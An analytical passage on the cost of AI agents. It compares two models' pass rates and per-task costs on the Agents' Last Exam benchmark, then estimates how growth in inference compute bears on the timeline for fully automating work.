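Models of similar ability differ greatly in cost. BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier* gives second-hand results from Agents' Last Exam, a test based on work in 55 professions. Claude Fable 5 passed 22% of the tasks at an average cost of $15.70 per task, and GPT-5.5 passed 24% at $3.80. That works out to about $71 and $16 per task passed. A firm would also have to pay someone to find the failures, which were more than three quarters of the attempts, so the price of an attempt is a poor measure of the cost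 of replacing a worker.

Demand can also push prices up while the technology gets cheaper. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected a shortage of compute for AI agents, which would raise the price of the best models and move everyday users to smaller ones. But capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, while the chips' raw compute grew 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold a year, a thousandfold increase takes about 4.5 years. If 100% AI initially needed 1,000 times as much inference as the world could supply, and the compute needed per task didn't fall, those 4.5 years would add to the time needed to cross the gap in training compute.
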